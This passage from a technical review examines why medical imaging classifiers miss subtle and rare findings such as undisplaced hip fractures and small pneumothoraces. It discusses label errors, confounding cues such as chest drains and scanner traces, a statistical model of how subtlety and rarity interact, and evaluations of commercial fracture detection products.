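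In one of these tasks, ResNet-18 eventually classified every training image correctly in both groups but remained less accurate on new images from the hard group. By analogy, a network could eliminate the training penalty for subtle fractures by memorizing those images, without learning a sign that helps it diagnose new patients. However, the amplification was modest, which suggests that most of the gap between easy and hard cases exists even when they do not compete in training.

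### When doctors miss the same cases

Most large datasets take their labels from doctors' reports. If the doctor misses a faint fracture and nobody corrects the report, the image enters the dataset labeled as normal. Oakden-Rayner warns in the thesis that errors like these, which depend on what the image shows, harm a network more than random errors do.

In the earlier example of 290 subtle fractures and 290 identical-looking unbroken hips, the best score with correct labels was 0.5. If doctors missed half of the fractures, only 145 of the 580 images are labeled "fracture". A network trained on those labels also learns the doctors' misses, so the best score falls to 145/580, or 0.25.

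When reporting doctors miss subtle fractures, their errors also inflate the network's measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients have a subtle fracture and the doctors found 60 of them. A network flags 50 of the 100, including 45 of the doctors' 60. Measured against the reports, its sensitivity is 45/60, or 75%, but its true sensitivity is 50%. The five fractures that the network found and the doctors missed count as false alarms.

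CT can reveal many of these missed cases. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues paired 1,707 chest radiographs with CT scans taken within two weeks, or within two days for conditions that change quickly. CT confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, and radiologists judged that 1,592 of them (45%) were not visible on the radiograph. Among nodules, 588 of 783 (75%) were not visible. Most of these were smaller than 6 mm, and the team classed all nodules of that size as not visible. Others were hazy, lay behind the heart or diaphragm, or overlapped with other disease.

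The team excluded invisible findings when calculating the sensitivity of two commercial products. This is reasonable for judging how well software reads a film, but a patient might want to know how often the examination finds the disease. Even if a product detected all 195 visible nodules, it would have found only a quarter of the nodules seen on CT. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, another study from 2026, also excluded nodules under 6 mm and traces of pleural fluid. High sensitivities in studies like these do not apply to the smallest findings.

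Measured sensitivity can change considerably with the choice of reference standard. In work by Kim and colleagues, cited by Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues, one algorithm had a sensitivity of 69.6% against findings marked with the help of CT and 82.7% against findings that readers had agreed on from the radiographs alone. There is no perfectly neutral way to decide what is visible on a radiograph, because radiologists who know the CT result notice signs they would otherwise have missed.

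### Small collapsed lungs and small effusions

Nakamura and colleagues used CT to measure the size of each pneumothorax (collapsed lung), so their size groups did not depend on what anyone had seen on the radiograph. They tested a commercial product, CXR-AID, on radiographs of patients lying on their backs in an emergency department or intensive care unit. Each patient had a CT scan within six hours of the radiograph. They counted each side of the chest separately, which gave 114 sides with a pneumothorax and 340 without.

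The software's sensitivity was 97.4% (95% confidence interval 84% to 99.6%) for pneumothoraces more than 35 mm deep and 44.9% (33% to 57%) for smaller ones. Of the 38 it missed, 37 were small. Chest drains were about equally common among detected and missed cases, so they probably do not explain the difference.

Sensitivity depended on the location of the air as well as the amount. It was 69.5% for air in the upper part of the chest and 37.5% for air in the lower part. Each extra 10 mm of air at the top of the lung multiplied the odds of detection by 4.3, compared with 1.3 at the base. When a patient lies down, air at the base tends to collect in front of the lung, where it does not produce a clear edge on a frontal film. The odds of detection were also 84% lower if the patient was rotated, so the same amount of air can be much harder to see on some films than on others.

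Evidence on effusions is less direct because the studies did not measure fluid volume. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, from 2023, software had a sensitivity of 0.74, compared with 0.88 for radiologists' written reports. The paper suggests that the radiologists benefited from the side view, which the software did not use.

Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues more recently reported two products' sensitivity for effusions that were visible on the frontal film. One product's sensitivity was 72.3% on standard films but only 44.7% on portable ones, which hospitals use for patients too ill to travel to the X-ray room. The other's was 85.6% and 82.6%, respectively. Both products analysed the same portable films, so poor image quality alone cannot explain the first product's low sensitivity on them.

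### Where human and machine errors differ

Six doctors, three specialists and three residents, also read films from the pneumothorax study, first without the software and then with its markings.

| | Sensitivity, all sizes | Sensitivity, over 35 mm | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 61.0% | 97.4% | 94.3% |
| Residents alone | 46.8% | 71.4% | 96.7% |
| Residents with software | 57.3% | 88.9% | 96.2% |
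| Specialists alone | 65.6% | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Specialists with software | 68.0% | 97.2% | 95.6% |

The specialists found 94.4% of the large cases but only 65.6% of all cases, so they too must have missed many small ones. Each group had only three doctors, and each doctor read a different selection of films, so small differences between the rows mean little.

The software mainly helped the residents find large pneumothoraces, many of which they had overlooked. It also helped the specialists avoid false alarms. It did not significantly improve either group's sensitivity to small pneumothoraces. Either the software missed the same cases as the doctors, or the doctors did not trust its markings on faint findings. The published results do not show which explanation is correct, but in either case a hospital could not rely on doctors using this software to catch small pneumothoraces.

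Doctors and software differ more when one has information that the other lacks. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a 2024 study, radiologists working with a commercial product identified substantially more effusions than the product did alone, probably in part because radiologists can use a side view. The product alone reported 2.4 to 3 times as many fractures, pneumonias and nodules as the radiologists did, many of them false alarms.

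Software can also detect signs that people tend to overlook. In *When the Diaphragm Deceives*, a product flagged fluid on both sides of the chest, and ultrasound confirmed it. Much of the fluid lay beneath the right lung, where it can look like a slightly raised diaphragm. According to the report, many human readers might have missed it. This is a single published success, so it doesn't show how often software catches such signs.

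## Can subtlety and rarity be told apart from each other and from other causes?

A subclass can be both subtle and rare, and each problem then makes the other worse. Bad labels and misleading cues can also lower a network's sensitivity to that subclass, so a list of missed cases is rarely enough to explain why the network missed them.

### A model with two bell curves

Suppose the scores of normal images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or N(0,1), and the scores of one subclass follow N(*d*,1), where the separation *d* is smaller for fainter findings. There are *r* normal images for every image in the subclass.

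Raising the cut *t* slightly removes some false alarms but adds some misses. At the cut with the fewest total errors, these changes cancel out, because equal numbers of normal and subclass images have the score *t*:

r · φ(t) = φ(t − d)

Here φ(*x*) is the height of N(0,1) at *x*, which is proportional to exp(−*x*²/2). Taking logarithms gives ln r − t²/2 = −(t − d)²/2, and therefore

t = d/2 + (ln r)/d

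A subclass image scores above this cut with probability Φ(*d* − *t*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of N(0,1) that lies below *x*. So

sensitivity = Φ(d/2 − (ln r)/d)

*A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) gives a more general formula that also includes the ratio of training examples to measured features. When that ratio is 1, the formula is the same as this one.

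| Separation *d* | AUC | Sensitivity, r = 1 | Sensitivity, r = 10 | Sensitivity, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (faint) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 8 (obvious) | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Each tenfold increase in *r* raises the best cut by 2.3/*d* standard deviations, so rarity does the most harm when *d* is small. Raising *r* from 10 to 100 lowers sensitivity by 34 percentage points for the faint finding, 12 for the middle one and almost nothing for the obvious one. The AUC doesn't change with *r*.

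Subtlety and rarity together lower sensitivity by more than the sum of their separate effects. With *d* = 4 and *r* = 10, sensitivity is 0.92. Making the finding ten times rarer lowers sensitivity by 12 points, and halving *d* lowers it by 48. Doing both lowers it by 82 points, 22 more than the two separate losses combined. Those 22 points cannot be assigned to either cause, because removing either one would recover them.

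Denil and Trappenberg (2011), in *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance on the SVM Classifier*, found a similar interaction in support vector machines, an older type of classifier. They generated artificial data with two classes, controlling how much the classes overlapped and what share of the data belonged to the larger one. With plenty of training data, imbalance alone hardly mattered, and overlap alone lowered the F1 score about as much as it would for the best possible classifier. Together, overlap and imbalance lowered the score far more than their separate effects predicted. Denil and Trappenberg attributed the extra loss to a hidden form of overfitting, but the formula above produces an extra loss even for a perfectly trained classifier, so overfitting may not fully explain it. *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance*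 (2020) also reports that performance on other artificial datasets falls most steeply when both problems are present.

### What a shared operating point changes

The model assumes bell curves of equal width and treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. It also keeps *d* fixed as the subclass becomes rarer, although a network with fewer examples may learn the signs less well. Finally, its cut is optimized for one subclass, whereas a fracture classifier uses a single cut for every type of fracture.

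With a shared cut *t*, the sensitivity for subclass *k* is

sₖ = Φ(dₖ − t)

Subclass prevalence no longer appears in the formula. It can still matter, but only by changing the scores that the network learns to give.

Suppose the cut is 2.58, which wrongly flags 0.5% of normal images. The network then finds 92% of cases with *d* = 4 but only 28% of the faint cases, with *d* = 2. Lowering the cut to 1.28 helps the faint cases most, raising these figures to 99.7% and 76%, but the network then flags 10% of normal images. To find 95% of the faint cases, it would have to flag 36% of normal images.

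*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes poor ranking, which requires a better model, from a shift in scores, which a different threshold can correct. The researchers tested 117 chest radiograph models at each of two hospitals and found no significant difference in AUC between race groups. But at the shared threshold, false-alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. They suggest that developers examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

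A hospital may have a patient's race on record before anyone reads the film, which would let it set a separate threshold for each racial group. It can't do this for subtle fractures because it doesn't know in advance which patients have them, so it can only lower the threshold for everyone.

### What the hip data can identify

The Adelaide network found 91.1% of cervical fractures and 98.7% of subcapital ones. In the model with a shared cut, the average cervical fracture therefore scored 1.35 standard deviations above the cut and the average subcapital fracture 2.23. Cervical fractures were half as common, so the network may have had too few examples to learn from. Or more of them may have been barely displaced, which would make them harder to see. Either explanation, or any mixture of the two, could produce this difference.

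A table of fracture location by displacement would let readers compare cervical and subcapital fractures with the same displacement, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not publish one.

The network did better on subtrochanteric fractures, which were even rarer, but the group was small and its fractures may have been more displaced, so this result is not enough to separate the effects of rarity and subtlety.

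More patients would narrow the margins of error but would not separate the effects of subtlety, rarity and other causes. The network has only one sensitivity for each type of fracture, and the number of training examples, the visibility of the signs, the accuracy of the labels and misleading cues could all have affected it. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) makes a general version of this argument about fairness between patient groups. It argues that one can construct opposing causal models that fit any training set equally well. To choose between them, researchers need outside knowledge or an experiment that changes one cause while holding the others constant.

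### Wrong labels

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran such an experiment with the everyday photographs of CIFAR-100. They gave random wrong class labels to 25% of the training images of dolphins and mountains. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.73 for mountains and from 0.78 to 0.73 for dolphins. With the usual 100 test images per subclass, the drop for mountains is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002), but the drop for dolphins could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.4).

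Removing 75% of the mountain images lowered accuracy to 0.71, and mislabelling 25% of them lowered it to almost the same level. Someone who saw only the final accuracy could not tell whether the training set had too few mountain images or too many wrong labels.

Doctors' errors are less random than these, because a missed fracture always gets the label "normal". Jones and Glocker imitated such errors by labelling 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They did this for 11 combinations of dataset and patient group, such as women in a collection of chest radiographs. For each combination, they trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then tested them all on the original labels.

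The altered labels did not significantly reduce accuracy when a network distinguished the groups with an AUC below 0.9. The mislabelled group could then benefit from the other group's correct labels. When the groups were easy to tell apart, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy, because the network could learn a separate, wrong rule for it.

By the same reasoning, bad labels should do more harm to a subclass that looks unlike the rest of its class. Worn joints in MURA are a likely example. The original labels missed 40% of them, and a narrowed joint space looks little like a fracture or a steel plate, so correct labels for fractures and plates would not help a model much in detecting worn joints.

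### The chest drain

The best-known example of a misleading cue comes from ChestX-ray14. A radiologist auditing the errors of a network trained on this collection noticed that many of the pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs) it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one.

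Drains were present in 80% of these cases, so most of the patients had already received treatment. When the network flagged a film, the flag was correct 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there was not. (If both AUCs used the same negative films, the overall AUC should be about 0.91. The paper reports 0.87, so the comparison groups probably differed.)

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not measure the effect of the drain alone. Cases without a drain were also the smaller subclass, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small, untreated pneumothoraces are easy to miss, which they think might have exaggerated the difference.

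Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, came closer to separating the effect of the drain from that of the pneumothorax's size. They tested CheXNet, a network trained on the same collection, on 6,258 chest radiographs of patients lying on their backs. Two medical students recorded whether each radiograph showed a pneumothorax, how deep it was and whether there was a chest drain, and a radiology resident reviewed the doubtful cases.

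The team compared films that showed a pneumothorax but no tube with films that showed a tube but no pneumothorax. The network's AUC was 0.59 for pneumothoraces less than 1 cm deep, 0.48 for those of 1 to 2 cm and 0.55 for those deeper than 2 cm. If it relied on lung signs, it should have done well at least on the large cases. In the opposite comparison, where only the films with a pneumothorax showed a tube, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88.

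Small size cannot explain the whole failure, because the misleading tube offset the effect of even large pneumothoraces. But this comparison is an extreme case, since only 13% of the films without a pneumothorax showed a tube. With all films included, the AUC was highest for the largest pneumothoraces (0.82), so size mattered too.

These results come from old networks, and a retest of a commercial system found no such weakness. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR on 2,557 examinations. For simple pneumothorax, the kind that does not push the heart and windpipe to one side, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 when no chest drain was present. The adjusted 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.002 to 0.011, well within the team's limit of 0.05 for an important loss.

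The software's manufacturer funded the study and employed most of its authors, though co-author Oakden-Rayner declared no competing interests. The test films came from the same population as the training films, and only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The paper reports AUCs but not the sensitivity at the threshold set in the installed software.

Seah and colleagues attribute the result to detailed labelling. Their network learned 124 separate findings, including drains, so it should have been less likely to treat a drain as part of a pneumothorax. The AUC fell most, to 0.968, for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup without its own label in training. But the team acknowledges that air is also harder to see on films of these patients. The study cannot show how much the labelling helped because the team did not train a second version of the network on fewer labels.

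Developers can also remove the drain as a cue. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (2023) describes two systems whose developers excluded every film with a drain and marked each pneumothorax with a box. Both systems had AUCs above 0.94. In the more recent CXR-AID test, drains did not seem to explain the missed cases.

### Confounding in another hip fracture model

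Some misleading cues are harder to see than a drain. An emergency department sees many patients who have fallen and may use its own scanner, so a model could use faint traces of that scanner in an image to predict a fracture. The department is then a confounding variable, meaning that it is associated with both the image and the diagnosis.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Their classifier identified the scanner model from the image with an AUC of 1.00, but detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Hospital variables alone predicted fracture better, with an AUC of 0.89.

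To find out what the classifier relied on, the team paired the 207 test fractures with unbroken hips from increasingly similar patients.

| How the team chose the unbroken hips | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex, as nearly as possible | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in hospital variables, such as scanner and priority | 0.52 |

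The last AUC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier did no better than guessing. Almost all of its apparent performance came from the patients' circumstances. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this.

Badgeley and colleagues applied the same procedure to the Adelaide network, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding. The result is still good evidence that the network recognized fractures in general, but an overall AUC is a poor measure of performance on a subclass as small as subtle fractures.

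The two hip models also differed in other ways. The Mount Sinai classifier learned from only 572 fractures, on whole films shrunk to 299 pixels a side. A language program extracted the labels from radiologists' notes and counted a fracture anywhere in the image. The team suggests that the shortage of fractures may have led the classifier to use related variables instead of learning the signs of a fracture. If so, rarity led to the confounding, and the two are not competing explanations here. Shrinking the films could have had a similar effect by erasing fracture lines but leaving traces of the scanner.

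### An experiment that could separate the causes

A factorial experiment varies several causes in every combination. For hip fractures, researchers could start with a large set of accurately labelled films, pick one type of fracture and vary four factors.

| Cause | Favourable condition | Unfavourable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 1,000 training examples of this type | 100 training examples |
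| Faintness | Original fracture line | Fracture line digitally reduced to half its contrast |
| Wrong labels | All correct | 25% of this type labelled "no fracture" |
| Misleading cue | A small marker equally common on all films | The marker mostly on films of other fractures |

This gives 16 combinations. Training ten networks for each would show how much results vary by chance. The test films would have the same contrast as the training films, but with correct labels and no marker. The researchers would replace any fractures they removed with fractures of other types to keep the total number constant.

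They would also need to keep the number of training updates the same. *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification* (2026) warns that comparing small and full datasets changes the class proportions and the number of updates as well as the amount of data. Models trained on 50 images of each class found more cases of the scarcer skin conditions than some models trained on the full dataset, but their sensitivity to melanoma remained low, so balancing the classes evidently did not remove every difficulty.

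With a fixed false-alarm rate, the interaction between rarity and faintness would be

I = s(rare) + s(faint) − s(neither) − s(both)

where each *s* is the sensitivity under that condition. A value above zero would mean that the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses. Comparing two independent groups of fractures would require about 200 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Testing every network on the same fractures would reduce that number, but the 38 subtle fractures in the Adelaide analysis would probably still be too few.

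### How close recent studies come

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, combined wrong labels with differences in group size. They trained networks to classify breasts on mammograms as dense or non-dense. They mislabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as non-dense, in one scanner maker's images at a time. They repeated this in a random third of the images, which a network could not distinguish from the rest.

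The team set each cutoff to give a 10% false-alarm rate on a separate set of images, whose labels were either correct or wrong in the same way. The table gives the sensitivity to dense breasts in the mislabelled group, always measured against the correct labels.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels also used to set the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
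| Fujifilm | 3% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| Random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

When only the training labels were wrong, the small, recognizable groups lost 13 to 17 points and the large one lost 2. The network still separated dense from non-dense Hologic images well, and a threshold set with correct labels compensated for the change in their scores. When the labels used to set the threshold were also wrong, sensitivity for Hologic images fell to 0.518. Many correct detections then counted as false alarms, which raised the threshold.

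The same rate of labelling error can therefore do almost no harm or a lot, depending on the size of the group and how the developers choose the cutoff. But the three makers' images may differ in ways other than how many there are, and the experiment didn't vary how faint the signs were.

Simulated images allow better control of faintness. *T-SYNTH* (2025) describes a set of simulated breast images in which detection improved with larger lesions, denser lesions and less dense breast tissue. Neither rarity nor labelling errors can explain these results, because the subgroups were equally large and the labels came from the simulation. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography AI*, had found the same effects of lesion and breast density in an earlier simulated collection.

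Another approach is to train a network only on healthy images and have it flag anything unusual. Such a network sees no disease in training, so no type of lesion can be rarer than another in its training data. *Unsupervised Detection of Post-Stroke Brain Abnormalities* (2025) reports that two networks of this kind reliably detected large lesions but often missed small ones. In *MIRTO* (2026), similar networks found 92% to nearly 100% of large brain lesions on MRI but only 4% to 7% of small ones, at most 12 of 165. Most of the missed lesions scored above the median for the patient's healthy tissue, but so does half of that tissue, so lowering the detection threshold enough to catch them could cause many false alarms.

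None of these experiments varied both faintness and the number of training examples. Simulated images would make this fairly easy, because researchers could generate as many small or faint lesions as each condition required. They would still have to confirm the result on real radiographs.

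## Do newer fracture systems still miss these cases, and what does a miss cost?

Hospitals have now tested several commercial fracture products on their own patients. These tests show whether similar misses occur in software that doctors already use, but they cannot separate the causes of a miss, because the hospitals did not control how the vendors trained the products. Most of the products still do worse on fractures that are hard to see, but one test on undisplaced hip fractures found almost no such weakness.

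### Undisplaced and occult hip fractures

In *Automatic Hip Fracture Identification and Functional Subclassification with Deep Learning* (2019), Krogue, Cheng and colleagues trained an older network, a DenseNet, to sort hips into six categories, including displaced and undisplaced fractures of the femoral neck. Its AUC for detecting any fracture was 0.973, but it classified 42% of the undisplaced neck fractures (about 11 of 27) as normal, compared with none of the displaced ones.

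These fractures were faint, and the training set had only 113 of them. The team had also shrunk every hip image to 224 by 224 pixels. Heatmaps suggested that the network relied on the outline of the bone and gave little weight to the dark fracture line.

A later study had too few of these fractures to measure the problem. In *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence model*, Akbarian, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reported 96% sensitivity on 156 hip fractures and sorted them into the detailed categories surgeons use. Only three were classified as undisplaced fractures just below the femoral head, and the team gave no results for categories with fewer than four cases.

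Current products usually classify a radiograph as positive, doubtful or negative for fracture. BoneView, from the French company Gleamer, marks a fracture as positive at confidence above 90% and as doubtful at 50% to 90%. The two hip studies below excluded doubtful results from their main calculations. The sensitivities given here for those studies count doubtful results as detections, because they would normally prompt another look, and so differ slightly from the published figures.

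The strongest evidence that software can find undisplaced fractures comes from a German hospital. Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures shows excellent sensitivity*, ran BoneView on pelvic radiographs of 197 patients with an undisplaced femoral neck fracture and on 197 radiographs without a fracture. They compared its results with the radiologists' original reports.

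| | Positive | Doubtful | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures, BoneView | 189 | 6 | 2 |
| Fractures, radiologists | 160 | 22 | 15 |
| No fracture, BoneView | 1 | 8 | 188 |
| No fracture, radiologists | 0 | 6 | 191 |

BoneView's sensitivity was 99% (95% confidence interval 96% to nearly 100%), compared with 92% for the radiologists. Among the patients with a fracture who had a CT scan, 31 had a doubtful or negative radiology report, and BoneView marked 30 of these fractures as positive. Faint signs therefore don't always lead to misses, at least for a product developed on about 500,000 radiographs.

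The way the team selected patients probably made the result look somewhat better than it would in practice. They used the diagnosis at discharge to decide who had a fracture, so a patient whose fracture nobody found could not enter the fracture group. Such a patient might have been in the comparison group, since only 62 of those 197 cases had a CT scan. Some of the fractures may also have been fairly easy to see, because surgeons call a fracture "undisplaced" even when the femoral head has tilted and jammed into the neck, which changes the outline of the bone.

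*Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* (Christensen, Elsoe and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of this selection by including consecutive patients aged 60 or over at two Danish emergency departments. A panel of three radiologists and two surgeons, who did not know the software's results, decided which patients had a fracture. They used all available information, including follow-up films and any CT or MRI scans. The software, Milvue SmartUrgences, flagged 186 of 193 hip fractures, classified two as doubtful and missed five.

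Sensitivity hardly differed by location. The software missed three femoral neck fractures and two intertrochanteric ones, and it found all four subtrochanteric fractures. The paper does not give results by displacement, but it does report that when doctors ordered further scans, MRI showed a fracture in five patients and CT in six. The software had flagged seven of these 11 fractures on the original radiograph, classed one as doubtful and missed three.

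If no patient had both scans, the software missed three of these 11 fractures and two of the other 182, so its sensitivity was 73% for fractures found with a further scan and 99% for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the 73% figure is 39% to 94%, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.001).

The German and Danish results may differ because the products or the radiographs differ. In the German hospital, trauma teams often ordered CT scans without waiting for the radiologist's report, and 59% of the patients with a fracture had one. The Danish doctors scanned far fewer patients, so the 11 fractures in the Danish study were probably harder to see on the radiographs, and some may have been invisible.

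In the Danish results, the software's negative answers were also less reliable for the patients doctors worry about most. Overall, 5 of 261 negative answers were wrong (2%), but among patients whom doctors sent for a scan, 3 of 28 were wrong (11%, confidence interval 2% to 28%). Salzmann and colleagues suggest that a clear positive answer could sometimes make a confirmatory CT unnecessary. Cancelling a scan because of a negative answer would be much riskier.

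High sensitivity also came with many false alarms in Denmark. The software's result was positive or doubtful for 90 of the 346 patients without a hip fracture (26%), compared with 9 of 197 radiographs (5%) in the German study.

Two other recent studies describe the same kind of miss without giving a rate for it. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (2026), a model for children's hips missed five fractures at outside hospitals, mainly subtle or undisplaced ones. *Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma* (2026) reports that most of the fractures missed by a general-purpose language model were undisplaced. This is weak evidence that undisplaced fractures are harder to detect, since they could make up most of the misses just by being common among the patients.

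### Wrists, elbows and atypical fractures

A fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone on the thumb side of the wrist, often shows no clear line on the first radiograph. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of scaphoid fractures* (Hernáiz Ferrer, Bortolotto and colleagues, 2025) tested BoneView and a Danish product, RBfracture, on 264 patients with wrist injuries. Specialists had definitively diagnosed 174 of the patients from radiographs, and 80 of those had a fracture. The other 90 had needed a CT scan because their radiographs were doubtful or because symptoms persisted despite negative radiographs. CT showed a fracture in 51 of these 90, including 29 whose radiographs the specialists had reported as negative.

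Both products' sensitivity was about 20 percentage points lower in the patients who needed CT. Specificity also fell, from 85% to 64% for BoneView and from 98% to 82% for RBfracture. Lowering the cutoff would therefore not solve the problem, because it would further increase false alarms on these wrists.

*Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* (Altmann-Schneider, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested BoneView, RBfracture and Milvue Suite on 3,414 radiographs of children's lower legs, forearms and elbows. Paediatric radiologists set the reference diagnosis with access to clinical data and follow-up images. All three products found more than 98% of complete supracondylar fractures, which cross the upper arm bone just above the elbow. RBfracture found only 58% of buckle fractures in the same place, which dent the bone's outer layer without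 crossing the bone, while BoneView found more than 90%.

The table compares easier and harder groups of fractures in the recent studies that report enough detail. The Danish row again assumes that no patient had both scans.

| Study and product | Easier group | Sensitivity | Harder group | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salzmann and colleagues, BoneView | – | – | Undisplaced hip fractures | 99% (195 of 197) |
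| Christensen and colleagues, SmartUrgences | Hip fractures found without CT or MRI | 99% (180 of 182) | Hip fractures found on CT or MRI | 73% (8 of 11) |
| Hernáiz Ferrer and colleagues, BoneView | Scaphoid fractures clear to a specialist | 81% (65 of 80) | Scaphoid fractures that needed CT | 61% (31 of 51) |
| Hernáiz Ferrer and colleagues, RBfracture | Scaphoid fractures clear to a specialist | 70% (56 of 80) | Scaphoid fractures that needed CT | 47% (24 of 51) |
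| Altmann-Schneider and colleagues, RBfracture | Complete supracondylar fractures | Over 98% | Supracondylar buckle fractures | 58% |

An occult elbow fracture may show only as a pad of fat that fluid in the joint has pushed away from the bone. BoneView detected 41% of these displaced pads at the back of the elbow, RBfracture 74% and Milvue Suite 82%. A product that detects most visible elbow fractures can therefore still miss the only sign of an occult one.

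Some of the missed injuries were not especially faint. Altmann-Schneider and colleagues found dislocations on only 48 of the 1,198 elbow radiographs. BoneView detected 26 of them, Milvue Suite 31 and RBfracture 45, but nearly half of RBfracture's dislocation alerts were false. A fully dislocated elbow is usually easy to see, though a displaced radial head can be easy to overlook. The products may have missed dislocations because their training data contained few of them, but the vendors have not published how many.

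The same product can also perform differently on one type of fracture from study to study. Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, found that RBfracture detected a fracture in 92% of the children's X-ray examinations that had one, but found only 17 of 25 fractures (68%) of the radial condyle, on the outer side of the elbow. In the comparison by Altmann-Schneider and colleagues, all three products, including a newer version of RBfracture, found roughly 89% to 95% of these fractures. The software version was not the only difference, because Ziegner and colleagues left out fractures displaced by 3 mm or more, which made their 25 harder to see.

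Software can sometimes find scaphoid fractures that people miss. *Deep Learning in Scaphoid Fracture Detection and Healing Prediction*, a review, describes a 2025 network that detected 24 of 58 occult fractures (41%), while three clinical experts detected between 7% and 14%. An older system, described in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2021), detected 90% of occult fractures by using a second network to recheck every film the first had classified as negative. But the first network had a specificity of 92.1% and the second 71.6%. Multiplying these gives about 66%, so the pair would wrongly flag roughly a third of unbroken scaphoids.

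Atypical femoral fractures are rare and, at first, subtle. They are stress fractures of the thigh bone's shaft, associated with long-term use of certain osteoporosis drugs. According to *Epidemiology, Pathophysiology and Management of Atypical Femur Fractures*, clinicians without special training often miss incomplete ones, and audits show that radiology reports seldom identify these fractures as atypical. Software trained on such reports would learn the same errors.

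Missing an atypical femoral fracture can affect both legs. *Radiological Assessment of Atypical Femoral Fractures* (O'Brolchain, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) explains that the patient should stop taking the drug and that the other femur may also fracture. There is little evidence on how well software would detect these fractures in practice. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* (Atitallah, Ayena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies and found that most were single-centre studies and few tested their models on outside patients.

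### What a missed hip fracture does to the patient

Gill, Smith and colleagues estimate in *Investigation of Occult Hip Fractures* (2013) that doctors may miss up to 10% of hip fractures on the first radiographs. Other reviews give similar ranges. *Occult fractures of the proximal femur* gives 2–10%, and *Spectral computer-tomography and the ability to detect occult femoral neck and scaphoid* (2025) gives 3–10% for the femoral neck alone.

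These figures are shares of all hip fractures. Among patients whom doctors still suspect of having a fracture after a negative film, the share who have one is much higher. Gill and colleagues followed 92 such patients, and CT or MRI showed a fracture in 34 (37%). *Patients with Clinically Suspected but Unproven Hip Fractures* found fractures in 34 of 126 patients (27%), while *An Umbrella Review and Updated Meta-Analysis of Imaging Modalities* (2024) gives a pooled figure of 45% for the hip and femur. The share probably depends on how readily a hospital orders scans, because scanning more patients with mild symptoms will find more intact hips.

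Even CT can miss a fracture. In the study of 126 patients, 70 had a negative CT. Doctors sent seven of those patients for MRI, which showed a fracture in four. A software evaluation that relies on CT may therefore count some fractures as normal.

If nobody finds the fracture, a doctor may diagnose a bruise and let the patient put full weight on the leg. The broken pieces of bone can then move apart. *The Necessity of CT Hip Scans* lists displacement, later surgery and failure of the bone to heal among the possible results of a delayed diagnosis.

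Krogue and colleagues report that surgeons usually fix an undisplaced fracture of the femoral neck with screws, but replace part or all of the joint if the fracture is displaced. A patient whose fracture becomes displaced may therefore need an artificial joint when they could have kept their natural one. Displacement also threatens the blood supply to the femoral head. *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model* (2026) reports a 30–40% risk that part of the head will die after a displaced fracture.

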